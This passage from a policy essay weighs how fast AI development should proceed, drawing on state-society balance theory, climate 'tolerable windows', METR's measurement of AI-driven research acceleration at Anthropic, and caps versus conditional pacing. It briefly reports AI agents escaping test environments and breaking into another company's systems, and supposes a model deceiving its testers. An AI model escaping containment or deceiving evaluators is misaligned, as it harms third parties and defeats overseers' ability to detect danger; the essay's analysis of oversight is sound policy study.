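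Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also asked in September why companies needed Washington's permission to slow down. They don't legally need it. A company can cut its own research tomorrow, and Anthropic committed by itself to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its systems. But a company that slows down alone faces the same problem as a country that does, and may lose its customers and its influence over how others develop AI. A sincere company might therefore want a common rule. But a company seeking protection from competitors would ask for one too, so outsiders can't tell from the request which companies are sincere.

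### Whether steadier progress is faster

Most of these costs would be smaller if a moderate pace didn't delay progress. The writer Venkatesh Rao suggests that it doesn't, in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026): "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Parrack offers some evidence that a more careful AI company might progress faster in the long run, because it might avoid setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. During the summer its AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity.

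The argument supports only a modest slowdown. If a company working at full speed loses two months of every twelve to accidents, it makes ten months' progress in a year. A company that goes 10% slower and has no accidents makes almost eleven. But at half speed it makes only six, four fewer than the company that works at full speed and has accidents. Nobody has shown that a slower pace would have prevented OpenAI's accidents, and better security might have prevented them at the same speed.

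This argument is also in tension with the case for buying time. A steadier pace that gets companies to critical levels of capability just as soon may prevent accidents, but it provides none of the extra time that Amodei wants. A slowdown large enough to provide that time would also delay some of the benefits.

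## From two limits to a range of acceptable speeds

If moving too fast and moving too slowly are both dangerous, there may be a range of acceptable speeds between a lower limit and an upper one. Another name for this range is a corridor, though some writers on AI also use "corridor" for a balance of power between the state and society. The two ideas are connected, because a rapid change can upset a balance that would survive the same change made slowly.

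### The balance between state and society

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson described this balance in their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. A weak state can't enforce laws or provide services, while a strong state dominates a society too disorganised to resist it. Liberty is possible only in the space between, and staying there takes constant effort. In the getAbstract interview *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*, Acemoglu compares this effort to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, because the state and society both have to run very fast to keep up with each other. When the state takes on new tasks, citizens have to become more vigilant.

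Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) turned the idea into a model in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*. State and society compete for the country's income, and the side with more capacity usually wins. Each side's capacity decays unless it keeps investing. Investing is most worthwhile when the two are closely matched, because a little more capacity could then decide the outcome. For example, suppose each side adds 5 points of capacity a year when they are level but only 1 point when they are far apart, and each loses 2 points a year to decay. Both sides then gain 3 points a year when they are level and lose 1 when they are far apart.

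Capacity is also harder to build from a low level, so when the two sides are mismatched, the weaker side's capacity eventually falls to zero. The model therefore has three stable outcomes: a strong state with a strong society, a despotic state, and a weak state. Small disturbances don't move a country from one outcome to another, but a large one can. There are three outcomes only if both sides are fairly short-sighted. If they care enough about the future, every country ends up with a strong state and a strong society.

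Acemoglu and Robinson use war to show how the same pressure can have different effects. The threat from the Habsburgs led the Swiss cantons to build a common state while keeping their popular assemblies. In Brandenburg-Prussia, Frederick William persuaded the Estates, the local representative bodies, to grant him six years of revenue in 1653 and let him collect it himself. He used the money to build a bureaucracy and was soon taxing without their consent. By 1659 the Estates had confined themselves to local issues. In Montenegro, the clans resisted every attempt to create a state, even though they were often at war with the Ottomans. Acemoglu and Robinson chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so they are a weak test of it.

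### AI and the balance of power

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They think AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch every camera and punish every minor offence, although many laws work tolerably only because officers use discretion. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as it had learned to do from human drivers. Enforcing the rule as strictly against people would seem draconian. On the other side, billions of AI agents working for private users could generate more activity than regulators can follow and help people hide what they are doing.

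Samuel Hammond had already made speed central to his argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In his version of the pacing problem, private companies would adopt AI much faster than governments, partly because constitutional rights limit what governments may do with it. Liberal governments would therefore lose power relative to the rest of society.

In a later part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond uses ride-hailing apps as an example. In markets such as New York, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms. He expects slow governments to lose control of schools, policing and product safety in much the same way, until they break up or keep only a few core functions.

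Hammond calls his timeline informed speculation, and the taxi example supports only part of it. The example shows that a regulator can lose control of a market within five years, but New York's government survived, and many passengers preferred the new service. His argument also requires private organisations to adopt AI quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

### How a balance can set a maximum speed

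In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a shock is a single jump. But if each side needs time to build capacity, a change that would destroy the balance if it happened at once may be harmless when spread over several years.

Suppose the government and private groups start with equal capacity, and the balance between them survives as long as neither gets more than 10 points ahead. AI will add 30 points to the capacity of private groups, and the government can add 3 points a year to its own. If the transition takes five years, the government gains 15 points and ends 15 behind, so the balance fails. If it takes ten years, the government keeps up throughout. The shortest safe transition lasts six years and eight months, with private capacity growing by 4.5 points a year.

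In a country whose balance could survive a gap of 16 points, the maximum would be about 6.4 points a year. Acemoglu says in the getAbstract interview that the width of the corridor varies between societies, and he thinks Sweden and Switzerland may have the widest. AI could therefore arrive at a speed that one country can manage and another can't. He adds that widening the corridor deliberately is very difficult. Speeding up the government's response may therefore be the more practical way to raise the limit.

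In this example, a slower transition always makes the gap smaller, so the balance of power sets a maximum speed for AI but no minimum. It does set a minimum speed for government reform, since the government must add at least 20 points by the time private groups have added their 30. Any minimum speed for AI has to be based on what we would lose by delaying it.

### Combining the two dangers

State risk can supply this minimum. If h is the state risk per year and s the speed of progress, each unit of progress carries a state risk of h/s. If yearly transition risk rises with the square of speed (b = 2), each unit also carries a transition risk of k·s, where k measures how badly society copes with speed, so

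total risk per unit of progress = h/s + k·s

The first term falls as progress speeds up and the second rises. Together they are lowest at s = √(h/k), where the total is 2√(hk). If R is the most risk per unit that people will accept, the acceptable speeds run from

[R − √(R² − 4hk)] / 2k  to  [R + √(R² − 4hk)] / 2k

and there are none if R is below 2√(hk).

The values in the table are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI. The last column assumes that people accept a risk of up to 0.025 per unit.

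| Case | h | k | Safest speed | Risk at that speed | Acceptable speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Society copes better with speed | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.4 | 0.014 | 0.44 to 4.6 |
| Staying put is safer | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.22 to 2.3 |
| Staying put is more dangerous | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.024 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Society copes worse with speed | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.67 to 1 |
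| Society copes much worse | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.028 | None |

Over ten units of progress, the starting case gives an 18% probability of catastrophe at the safest speed and 22% at either limit. If people would accept a risk of only 0.021 per unit of progress, the range of acceptable speeds would shrink to between 0.73 and 1.37. At 0.02, only the safest speed would be acceptable, and below that no speed would be.

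Preparation widens the range. Halving k, for example by training more inspectors or securing hospital computers, raises the upper limit from 2 to about 4.6 and hardly changes the lower one. Halving h, for example by developing vaccines against engineered viruses, mainly makes it safer to go slowly. So governments that want faster progress and those that want more time both have reasons to prepare, though for different dangers.

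Total risk changes little near the safest speed. In the starting case, any speed between 0.8 and 1.25 keeps it within 2.5% of the minimum. This is a practical reason to aim for a range, since a government that can't identify the safest speed exactly adds little risk by missing it slightly.

The upper limit depends on the assumption about transition risk. If b were 1, only the lower limit would remain, and if h were zero, only the upper limit would remain. Going fast and going slowly may both have disadvantages without there being a range of acceptable speeds, because the range depends on how those disadvantages change with speed.

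### Tolerable windows in climate policy

Climate policy offers a precedent for limiting the rate of a change as well as its final size. The United Nations climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, and without threatening food production or sustainable economic development, but it sets no deadline.

In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change, known as the WBGU, proposed a way to put numbers on this. Most climate models start from a policy and predict its effects. The WBGU's *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995) used an "inverse scenario", which starts from the effects. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, later set out the method in full:

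1. Choose the outcomes that people should not have to accept.
2. Express them as limits on quantities that a model can calculate.
3. Work backwards to find the emissions that would stay within the limits.
4. Reject any path that would itself impose unacceptable costs.

The WBGU set two limits on warming. The first was a maximum temperature half a degree above that of the warmest period between recent ice ages, or about 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The second was a maximum rate of 0.2°C per decade.

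The rate mattered because the WBGU expected slower warming to leave more time to adapt. Petschel-Held and colleagues assumed that yearly damage rises with the square of the rate, the same relationship as b = 2. Warming by one degree in 50 years instead of 100 would therefore double the total damage.

In the model, the speed limit tightens as the temperature approaches its maximum. A quarter of a degree below the maximum, the permitted rate of warming is only 0.1°C per decade. A similar rule for AI would let companies move fairly quickly while their models were far from dangerous capabilities, and make the companies slow down as the models got closer.

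The choice of 0.2°C owed as much to politics as to science. Some studies estimated that warming at roughly this rate would cause damage of about 2% of GDP. Petschel-Held and colleagues thought the true figure might be 4 to 5% once extreme weather was included, and treated this as the most a country could bear. Their evidence was that West Germany had been transferring a similar share of GDP to East Germany each year, which had brought it close to the limit of what it could afford.

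The WBGU kept both limits in its 2003 report, *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century* (Graßl, Kokott and colleagues, 2003). By then the world had warmed by 0.6°C, so at the maximum rate the remaining 1.4°C would take 70 years. But the WBGU conceded that scientists could not yet derive such limits strictly from the damage the limits were meant to prevent. The limit on temperature has had more political success than the limit on speed. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming well below 2°C but sets no maximum rate.

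The method also limits how fast people have to change course. *Tolerable Windows and Safe Landing Approaches*, from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, describes a calculation that adds a third limit to the WBGU's two. Emissions should not have to fall by more than 4% a year, because faster cuts would cause too much economic pain. A range of paths satisfied all three limits. But a world that stayed at the top of the range for the first few decades would then have to cut emissions by the full 4% a year for many decades. Being within the range today therefore doesn't guarantee that an acceptable path remains.

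### What carries over to AI

People who disagree about the ideal speed of AI progress might still agree on some outcomes to avoid. They could decide, for example, that no more than 3% of workers should lose their jobs to AI in any year, and that hospitals should be able to secure their computers before a new hacking capability becomes widely available. They could then ask which paths would meet both conditions. Petschel-Held and colleagues point out that governments usually reach environmental agreements this way. The treaty to protect the ozone layer did not depend on a detailed comparison of all its costs and benefits.

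The backward calculation is much harder for AI. Petschel-Held and colleagues needed only three equations to connect emissions, carbon dioxide and temperature. Nobody has comparable equations connecting AI research to job losses or catastrophes. There isn't an agreed unit for measuring the speed of progress either. The WBGU could also use the geological record to see which temperatures modern ecosystems had survived, but there is no such record for AI.

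Emissions also add up in a way that AI risks may not. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so a limit on the world total makes sense. But a single company could build a dangerous AI model while the rest of the industry moved slowly. The industry's average speed would then be within the acceptable range even though the company creating the danger was moving much faster than the range allows.

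Choosing how much risk to tolerate is also difficult. *Spaces of anthropogenic CO₂ emissions compatible with climate boundaries* (Bossy, Ciais and colleagues, 2025) defines levels of safety as probabilities of staying within limits on warming, ocean acidification, sea-level rise and the melting of Arctic ice. AI policy could use probabilities too, but somebody would still have to choose them. Petschel-Held and colleagues mention that Dutch law entitles citizens to protection from a once-in-a-century flood but hardly from a vastly larger one. Societies often leave the rarest and worst disasters out of their safety standards, but many people worry most about such disasters when it comes to AI.

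Any fixed limit is also somewhat arbitrary. In the starting case, a speed of 2 is acceptable and a speed of 2.1 is not, although the risk differs by only 3%. The risk at a speed of 2 is 25% higher than at a speed of 1, yet both count as acceptable. Petschel-Held and colleagues accept that hard limits make economic sense only if damage rises extremely steeply beyond them. They defend the limits as a way to narrow the options before people negotiate over those that remain.

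### When no speed is acceptable

There may be no acceptable speed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h, and objected, "You need to stop the car!" When Amodei gave details in November, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate. Anthropic had promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If six more generations of models lead to the point of no return, this adds 84 days, while the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants for the whole industry would add 12 to 18 months.

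Whether slowing down is enough depends on how far ahead the driver can see. On a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 28 metres from 50 km/h. Slowing to 50 saves a driver who sees the edge 40 metres ahead, but a driver who sees only one metre ahead goes over at either speed. For AI, the visible distance is the warning that tests and minor accidents give before a model becomes dangerous. The stopping distance includes the time companies and governments take to recognise the warning, agree on a response and halt the work.

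Häggström is therefore right if the warning will be very short or absent. In arguing for studying today's more capable models, Amodei assumes that researchers can learn from them what to look for, so that the warning gets longer as AI advances. Neither can show how much warning there will be, and the amount may differ between dangers. A model's ability to help make a known virus might show up in tests months before release, while a model deceiving its testers might give no sign of it.

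When the IPCC's calculation finds no acceptable emissions path, accepting either more climate change or higher costs for cutting emissions can create one. Whether a range exists can depend on the tolerance alone. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a study of the risk that a major ocean circulation would shut down. In that study's model, even very stringent cuts could no longer keep the risk below 2%, but a world on a high-emissions path would lose the ability to keep it below 5% only in about 2035, and below 10% in about 2065.

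For AI, a third option is to stop. Häggström suggests that Anthropic could abandon the project. The formula for risk per unit of progress can't assess this option because it assumes that people will eventually complete the transition. A permanent stop would leave only the state risk, which is 1% a year in the starting case.

The formula can be applied to a temporary stop. In the starting case, ten units of progress carry a total risk X of at least 0.2. Halving k during a pause would lower that minimum to about 0.14, but each year of the pause would add 0.01. The pause would therefore reduce total risk only if halving k took less than about six years. An empty range is a reason to stop if people can use the time to prepare or are willing never to restart.

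### Limits that move and limits that conflict

The limits can change during the transition. If a more capable generation of models makes it 50% more dangerous to stay at the present level, the acceptable speeds in the table become 1 to 1.5. If it instead makes society 50% worse at coping with speed, they become 0.67 to 1. A steady speed of 0.8 would be too slow in the first case but acceptable in the second. If both happened at once, no speed would be acceptable. A government that fixed its speed in advance could therefore end up outside the acceptable range. It would need to know which danger had grown before deciding whether to speed up or slow down.

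Delaying a policy can also close off options. The IPCC report describes a model in which, if emissions continued as usual until 2040, it became impossible at any cost to limit the transformation of the world's ecosystems to 30%. Publishing a dangerous AI model's weights could have a similar effect.

Different groups also have different limits. In another calculation in the same report, one region's limit set the deadline. Emissions cuts had to start by 2015 to keep South Asia from losing more than 10% of its potential crop yield. Fairness between countries narrows the range too. The IPCC describes a rule that lets poorer countries delay their cuts until their emissions per person match those of richer ones. This left the richer countries a fairly narrow range, and if the world also waited until 2010 to act, they had very little room to choose.

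For AI, a speed is acceptable to everyone if it is within every group's lower and upper limits. Suppose people with incurable diseases need a speed of at least 1.5 to have a reasonable chance of treatment, and older office workers can cope with a speed of at most 1. No speed satisfies both groups. If retraining and wage insurance raised the workers' limit to 1.6, speeds between 1.5 and 1.6 would satisfy both. The IPCC describes a similar remedy, in which other regions pay to help the most vulnerable one adapt.

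A government could also set different speeds for different uses of AI, allowing rapid progress in medical research while slowing the automation of office work. This would help only if the two could be separated, and a model that can design drugs might also be able to do much of the office work. If neither remedy was available, the government would have to choose between a speed too slow for the patients and one too fast for the workers.

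## How to judge whether a rate of change is acceptable

Whichever speed a government prefers, it needs to know how fast AI is advancing and compare that speed with a benchmark, such as an earlier speed, the time people take to respond to new capabilities, or what the public will accept.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made the most detailed measurement so far. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, as well as growth in computing power and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a correct answer, about twice as fast as between March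 2024 and October 2025.

The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The result depends on which models the calculation includes. The table gives METR's estimates, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and two alternatives, one from blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) and one from a pseudonymous commenter's *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

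| Calculation | Speed since October 2025 (earlier speed = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's estimate before it added its newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's version, with a jump when Claude Mythos appeared | 1.63 |

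In Ord's terms, a single jump would be an advancement, and a steeper line would be a speed-up. Mowshowitz accepts that a jump could explain the public models taken alone, but thinks the unreleased ones rule this out. dprkay thinks there was a jump and a smaller speed-up.

METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

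software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Doubling the speed of progress would take 3.5 times as much work from researchers if nothing else changed, or twice as much if computing power for experiments also doubled. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research computing power would have more effect.

Either way, research labour has to grow considerably for overall progress to double, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on computing power as well as training methods, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If finding better methods depends equally on labour and experiments, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so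 she guesses that labour currently has to grow about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure but adds little support to it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample and how the company framed the questions. METR's past research had also shown that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

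Outsiders can't check most of the argument. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

### Measurements at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published a different measure. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining, so lower is better.

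Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Loss is a logarithm, so these rates are easier to understand as probabilities. A model that typically gave the correct next piece of code a 50% probability would reach about 51% after a year at the old rate, and about 58% at the new one.

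Loss can fail to reflect most of what users would call progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

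The recent pace of the fall in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the graph shows OpenAI catching up on delayed gains, and the seven-fold speed should not last.

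Google DeepMind's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company's own capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

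AI may be contributing a lot to research even when an index of progress holds steady. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work as it did a year ago, and AI lets researchers do twice as much work. Progress continues at the old speed, but without AI it would be half as fast.

### Why the measures disagree

Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, but this may have been a one-off gain that OpenAI had already received. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributed that to AI doing the research, because AI agents were not good enough yet. The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and METR's reasons for attributing Anthropic's acceleration to AI are among the material Anthropic removed. But the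 argument is a good reason not to treat one company's acceleration as the industry's.

The measured rate of change also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked for acceleration in four measures and found none in one of them. In that test, models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also found uneven progress, with models still improving quickly at tasks that a computer can check but remaining weaker at those requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

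METR's researchers have also suggested why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend when capability indexes didn't. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model might predict each word better than its predecessor but gain less from thinking for longer, and loss would reflect only the first change.

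Even on a perfect index, equal gains in points may not represent equal gains in ability. IQ has the same problem, since the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. If Anthropic's models gain twice as many points a year, they don't necessarily become useful, or dangerous, twice as fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

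### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy turns acceleration into a threshold. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

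Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version called a factor above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

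Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra replied that it appeared to have met it already, and in an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall speed, not on observations of its current models.

Counting expected progress helps because a company that waits for proof may get it too late. But it also leaves the date largely to the company's judgement. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, no one can tell 1.97 from 2, so a company that wanted to delay could argue for months about whether it had crossed the threshold.

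The threshold also can't show whether the new speed is acceptable, because that depends on the old speed. In the previous section's starting case, the safest speed was 1 and the acceptable range ran from 0.5 to 2. Doubling from 0.5 would reach the safest speed, doubling from 1 would reach the upper limit, and doubling from 1.5 would reach 3, well above the limit.

### Progress during the time it takes to respond

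Comparing progress with the speed of adjustment avoids this problem. We could measure how long companies take to detect an incident or fix a software flaw, how long a legislature takes to pass a rule, or how long displaced workers take to retrain. If the response takes T years and capabilities rise by r points a year, models gain r × T points before it is complete. If people can safely tolerate a gain of M points in that time, then

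maximum speed = M / T

For example, METR reviewed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and published its conclusions on 5 November, 113 days later. According to dprkay, Anthropic's models were gaining about 29 points a year on METR's graph. If that trend continued, they gained about nine points while the public waited for an outside opinion. At the earlier speed of about 15 points a year, they would have gained fewer than five.

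Suppose a regulator wants outside evaluators to publish their conclusions before models gain another five points. If evaluators take 113 days, models can gain at most about 16 points a year, so the old speed was acceptable and the new one is not. The regulator could slow the company down or help evaluators publish within 63 days. The five-point limit is only an illustration, and someone would have to justify a real limit by showing what could go wrong beyond it.

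The same dates can help to judge a waiting period. METR published its evaluation 85 days after it began work at Anthropic. An evaluation of that length would fit within 90 days, the longest wait Amodei proposes, but not within 60 days or the 14 days that Anthropic has promised to wait. The earlier review was not much quicker. METR published it on 8 May, and it concerned a report from February. More evaluators might shorten the process, since METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people.

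This method can mislead if it uses the wrong response time. Evaluators might publish in three months while the legislature takes three years to act on the findings. The relevant time is that of the slowest step needed to prevent serious harm, which may differ for each danger. A pace that gives hospitals enough time to install security updates might still leave workers too little time to retrain.

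Response times can also look good because monitoring is poor. Suppose one company detects five of its ten incidents, each after one day, and never notices the rest, while another detects all ten, each after three days. The first company has the shorter average response time, although the second monitors much better. A regulator would need to plant test incidents or inspect records independently to find out how many each company misses. Lorica argues that improvements in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of what models can do.

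### A fixed limit of 58% a year

Some people have proposed numerical limits without measuring adjustment in detail. A 2023 proposal would have limited growth in the computing power used to train the largest models to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a figure suggested by Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. That is growth of about 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the limit, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029. By the end of 2026, the limit would have reached about 10²⁵ operations, roughly a hundredth of what the leading models use.

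Supporters of the limit argued that an economy adjusts slowly. Students spend three to six years at university, many people stay in a job for five years or more, and governments change on a similar timescale. Supporters therefore estimated that society would need five to ten years to adjust to ChatGPT. They argued that releasing a better model in the meantime would bring more disruption but little extra benefit, because the quality of the model was not holding employers back.

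Critics replied that people don't have to adjust to each model separately. A firm that starts using AI late can go straight to the newest model, just as some countries adopted mobile phones without first building a full network of landlines. If adjusting to each model takes five years, a firm that skips one and adopts only its successor might need five years rather than ten. Some users also benefit almost at once. For example, a programmer can switch to a better model in an afternoon, even if most employers take years.

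The size of the limit doesn't follow from the reasoning, either. The limit would allow computing power to increase 10-fold to 100-fold over five to ten years, and nobody has shown that this is how much society can absorb in that time.

A limit on computing power also doesn't stop training methods from improving. By the estimate used earlier, the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. A developer that kept to the 58% limit could therefore increase its effective computing power almost five-fold a year. To hold effective growth to 58%, the regulator would have to cut the permitted computing power by nearly half each year. The proposal was easy to state and check, but it would have controlled the pace much less tightly than the 58% figure suggests.

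### Conditions or caps

A regulator could instead let developers advance whenever they show that doing so is safe. They would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this kind of rule conditional pacing, because it slows a company only if the company fails to meet a condition. A research compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. Such a cap is unconditional if it applies regardless of the evidence about safety.

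The AI Futures Project prefers caps for now. Nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, so the decision to accept one would depend on disputed judgements. Lifland thinks this is unavoidable given the current science. The chance of a mistake would also grow with each dangerous model assessed. If assessors wrongly accept one dangerous model in ten, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that they accept at least one of five dangerous generations in a row.

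Lifland adds that a condition has no force unless the regulator can restrict a company that fails it. The regulator would then need to know how the company uses its computing power, as it would to enforce a cap. If the regulator only delays training runs, there may be a rebound when it approves the next one, as there may be after a pause.

The best argument against a cap is that it doesn't make anyone find out whether the next model is safe. Suppose companies would reach a dangerous level of capability in two years, and a cap extends this to four. If researchers need six years to make that level safe, companies will still reach it two years too early. If researchers need only one, the world will wait two extra years for the benefits of AI. A condition that the next model be shown to be safe would hold companies back in the first case and let them proceed in the second, if assessors can judge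 this reliably.

The choice between capping progress and attaching conditions to particular models depends mainly on how good the assessments of those models are. When assessments are unreliable, a cap at least provides time without requiring anyone to judge each model correctly. As they improve, a regulator has more reason to attach conditions. A regulator can also do both, capping ordinary progress and having the power to stop a particular model. Lifland supports giving governments that power despite its problems, because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

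OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a combination of this kind, described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. A limit on loss would not have prevented gains as large as the 22-point improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3. Mowshowitz still considers loss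 useful, but points out that companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

### Asking people, and deciding

None of these methods can determine how much danger or disruption people should accept. One way to find out is to ask them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

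The public seems more worried. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The two results are hard to compare because AI progress has changed a great deal in the almost three years between them. A researcher who wanted the speed of 2023 to continue might now want a slowdown.

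People may also mean different things by "too fast". One person may be thinking of layoffs, another of AI in schools and a third of human extinction. A cap on research would do little for the second person, whose school could go on adopting existing models. The researchers had to answer on the assumption that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which excluded slowing capabilities while safety research continues, the policy many of them might prefer. A more informative survey would specify the speed in question and the tradeoff, such as a year's delay in new medicines in return for a stated reduction in risk.

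Expert evaluators are better placed than the public to estimate how fast models are improving and how long a defence takes to build. But they have no special authority to decide how many layoffs or what chance of catastrophe a country should tolerate. That decision seems to belong to elected governments, informed by the people who would be harmed. Many of those people live outside the countries where the leading companies are based and cannot vote there.

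AI companies have the best information about the pace, but also a financial interest in what governments do with it. The private version of Anthropic's August report was closer to METR's view than the public version was. Anthropic may be right that publishing all the evidence would help its competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding it from the government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary, so that elected officials can see the unpublished evidence.

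## Tools for setting the pace and how much they slow progress

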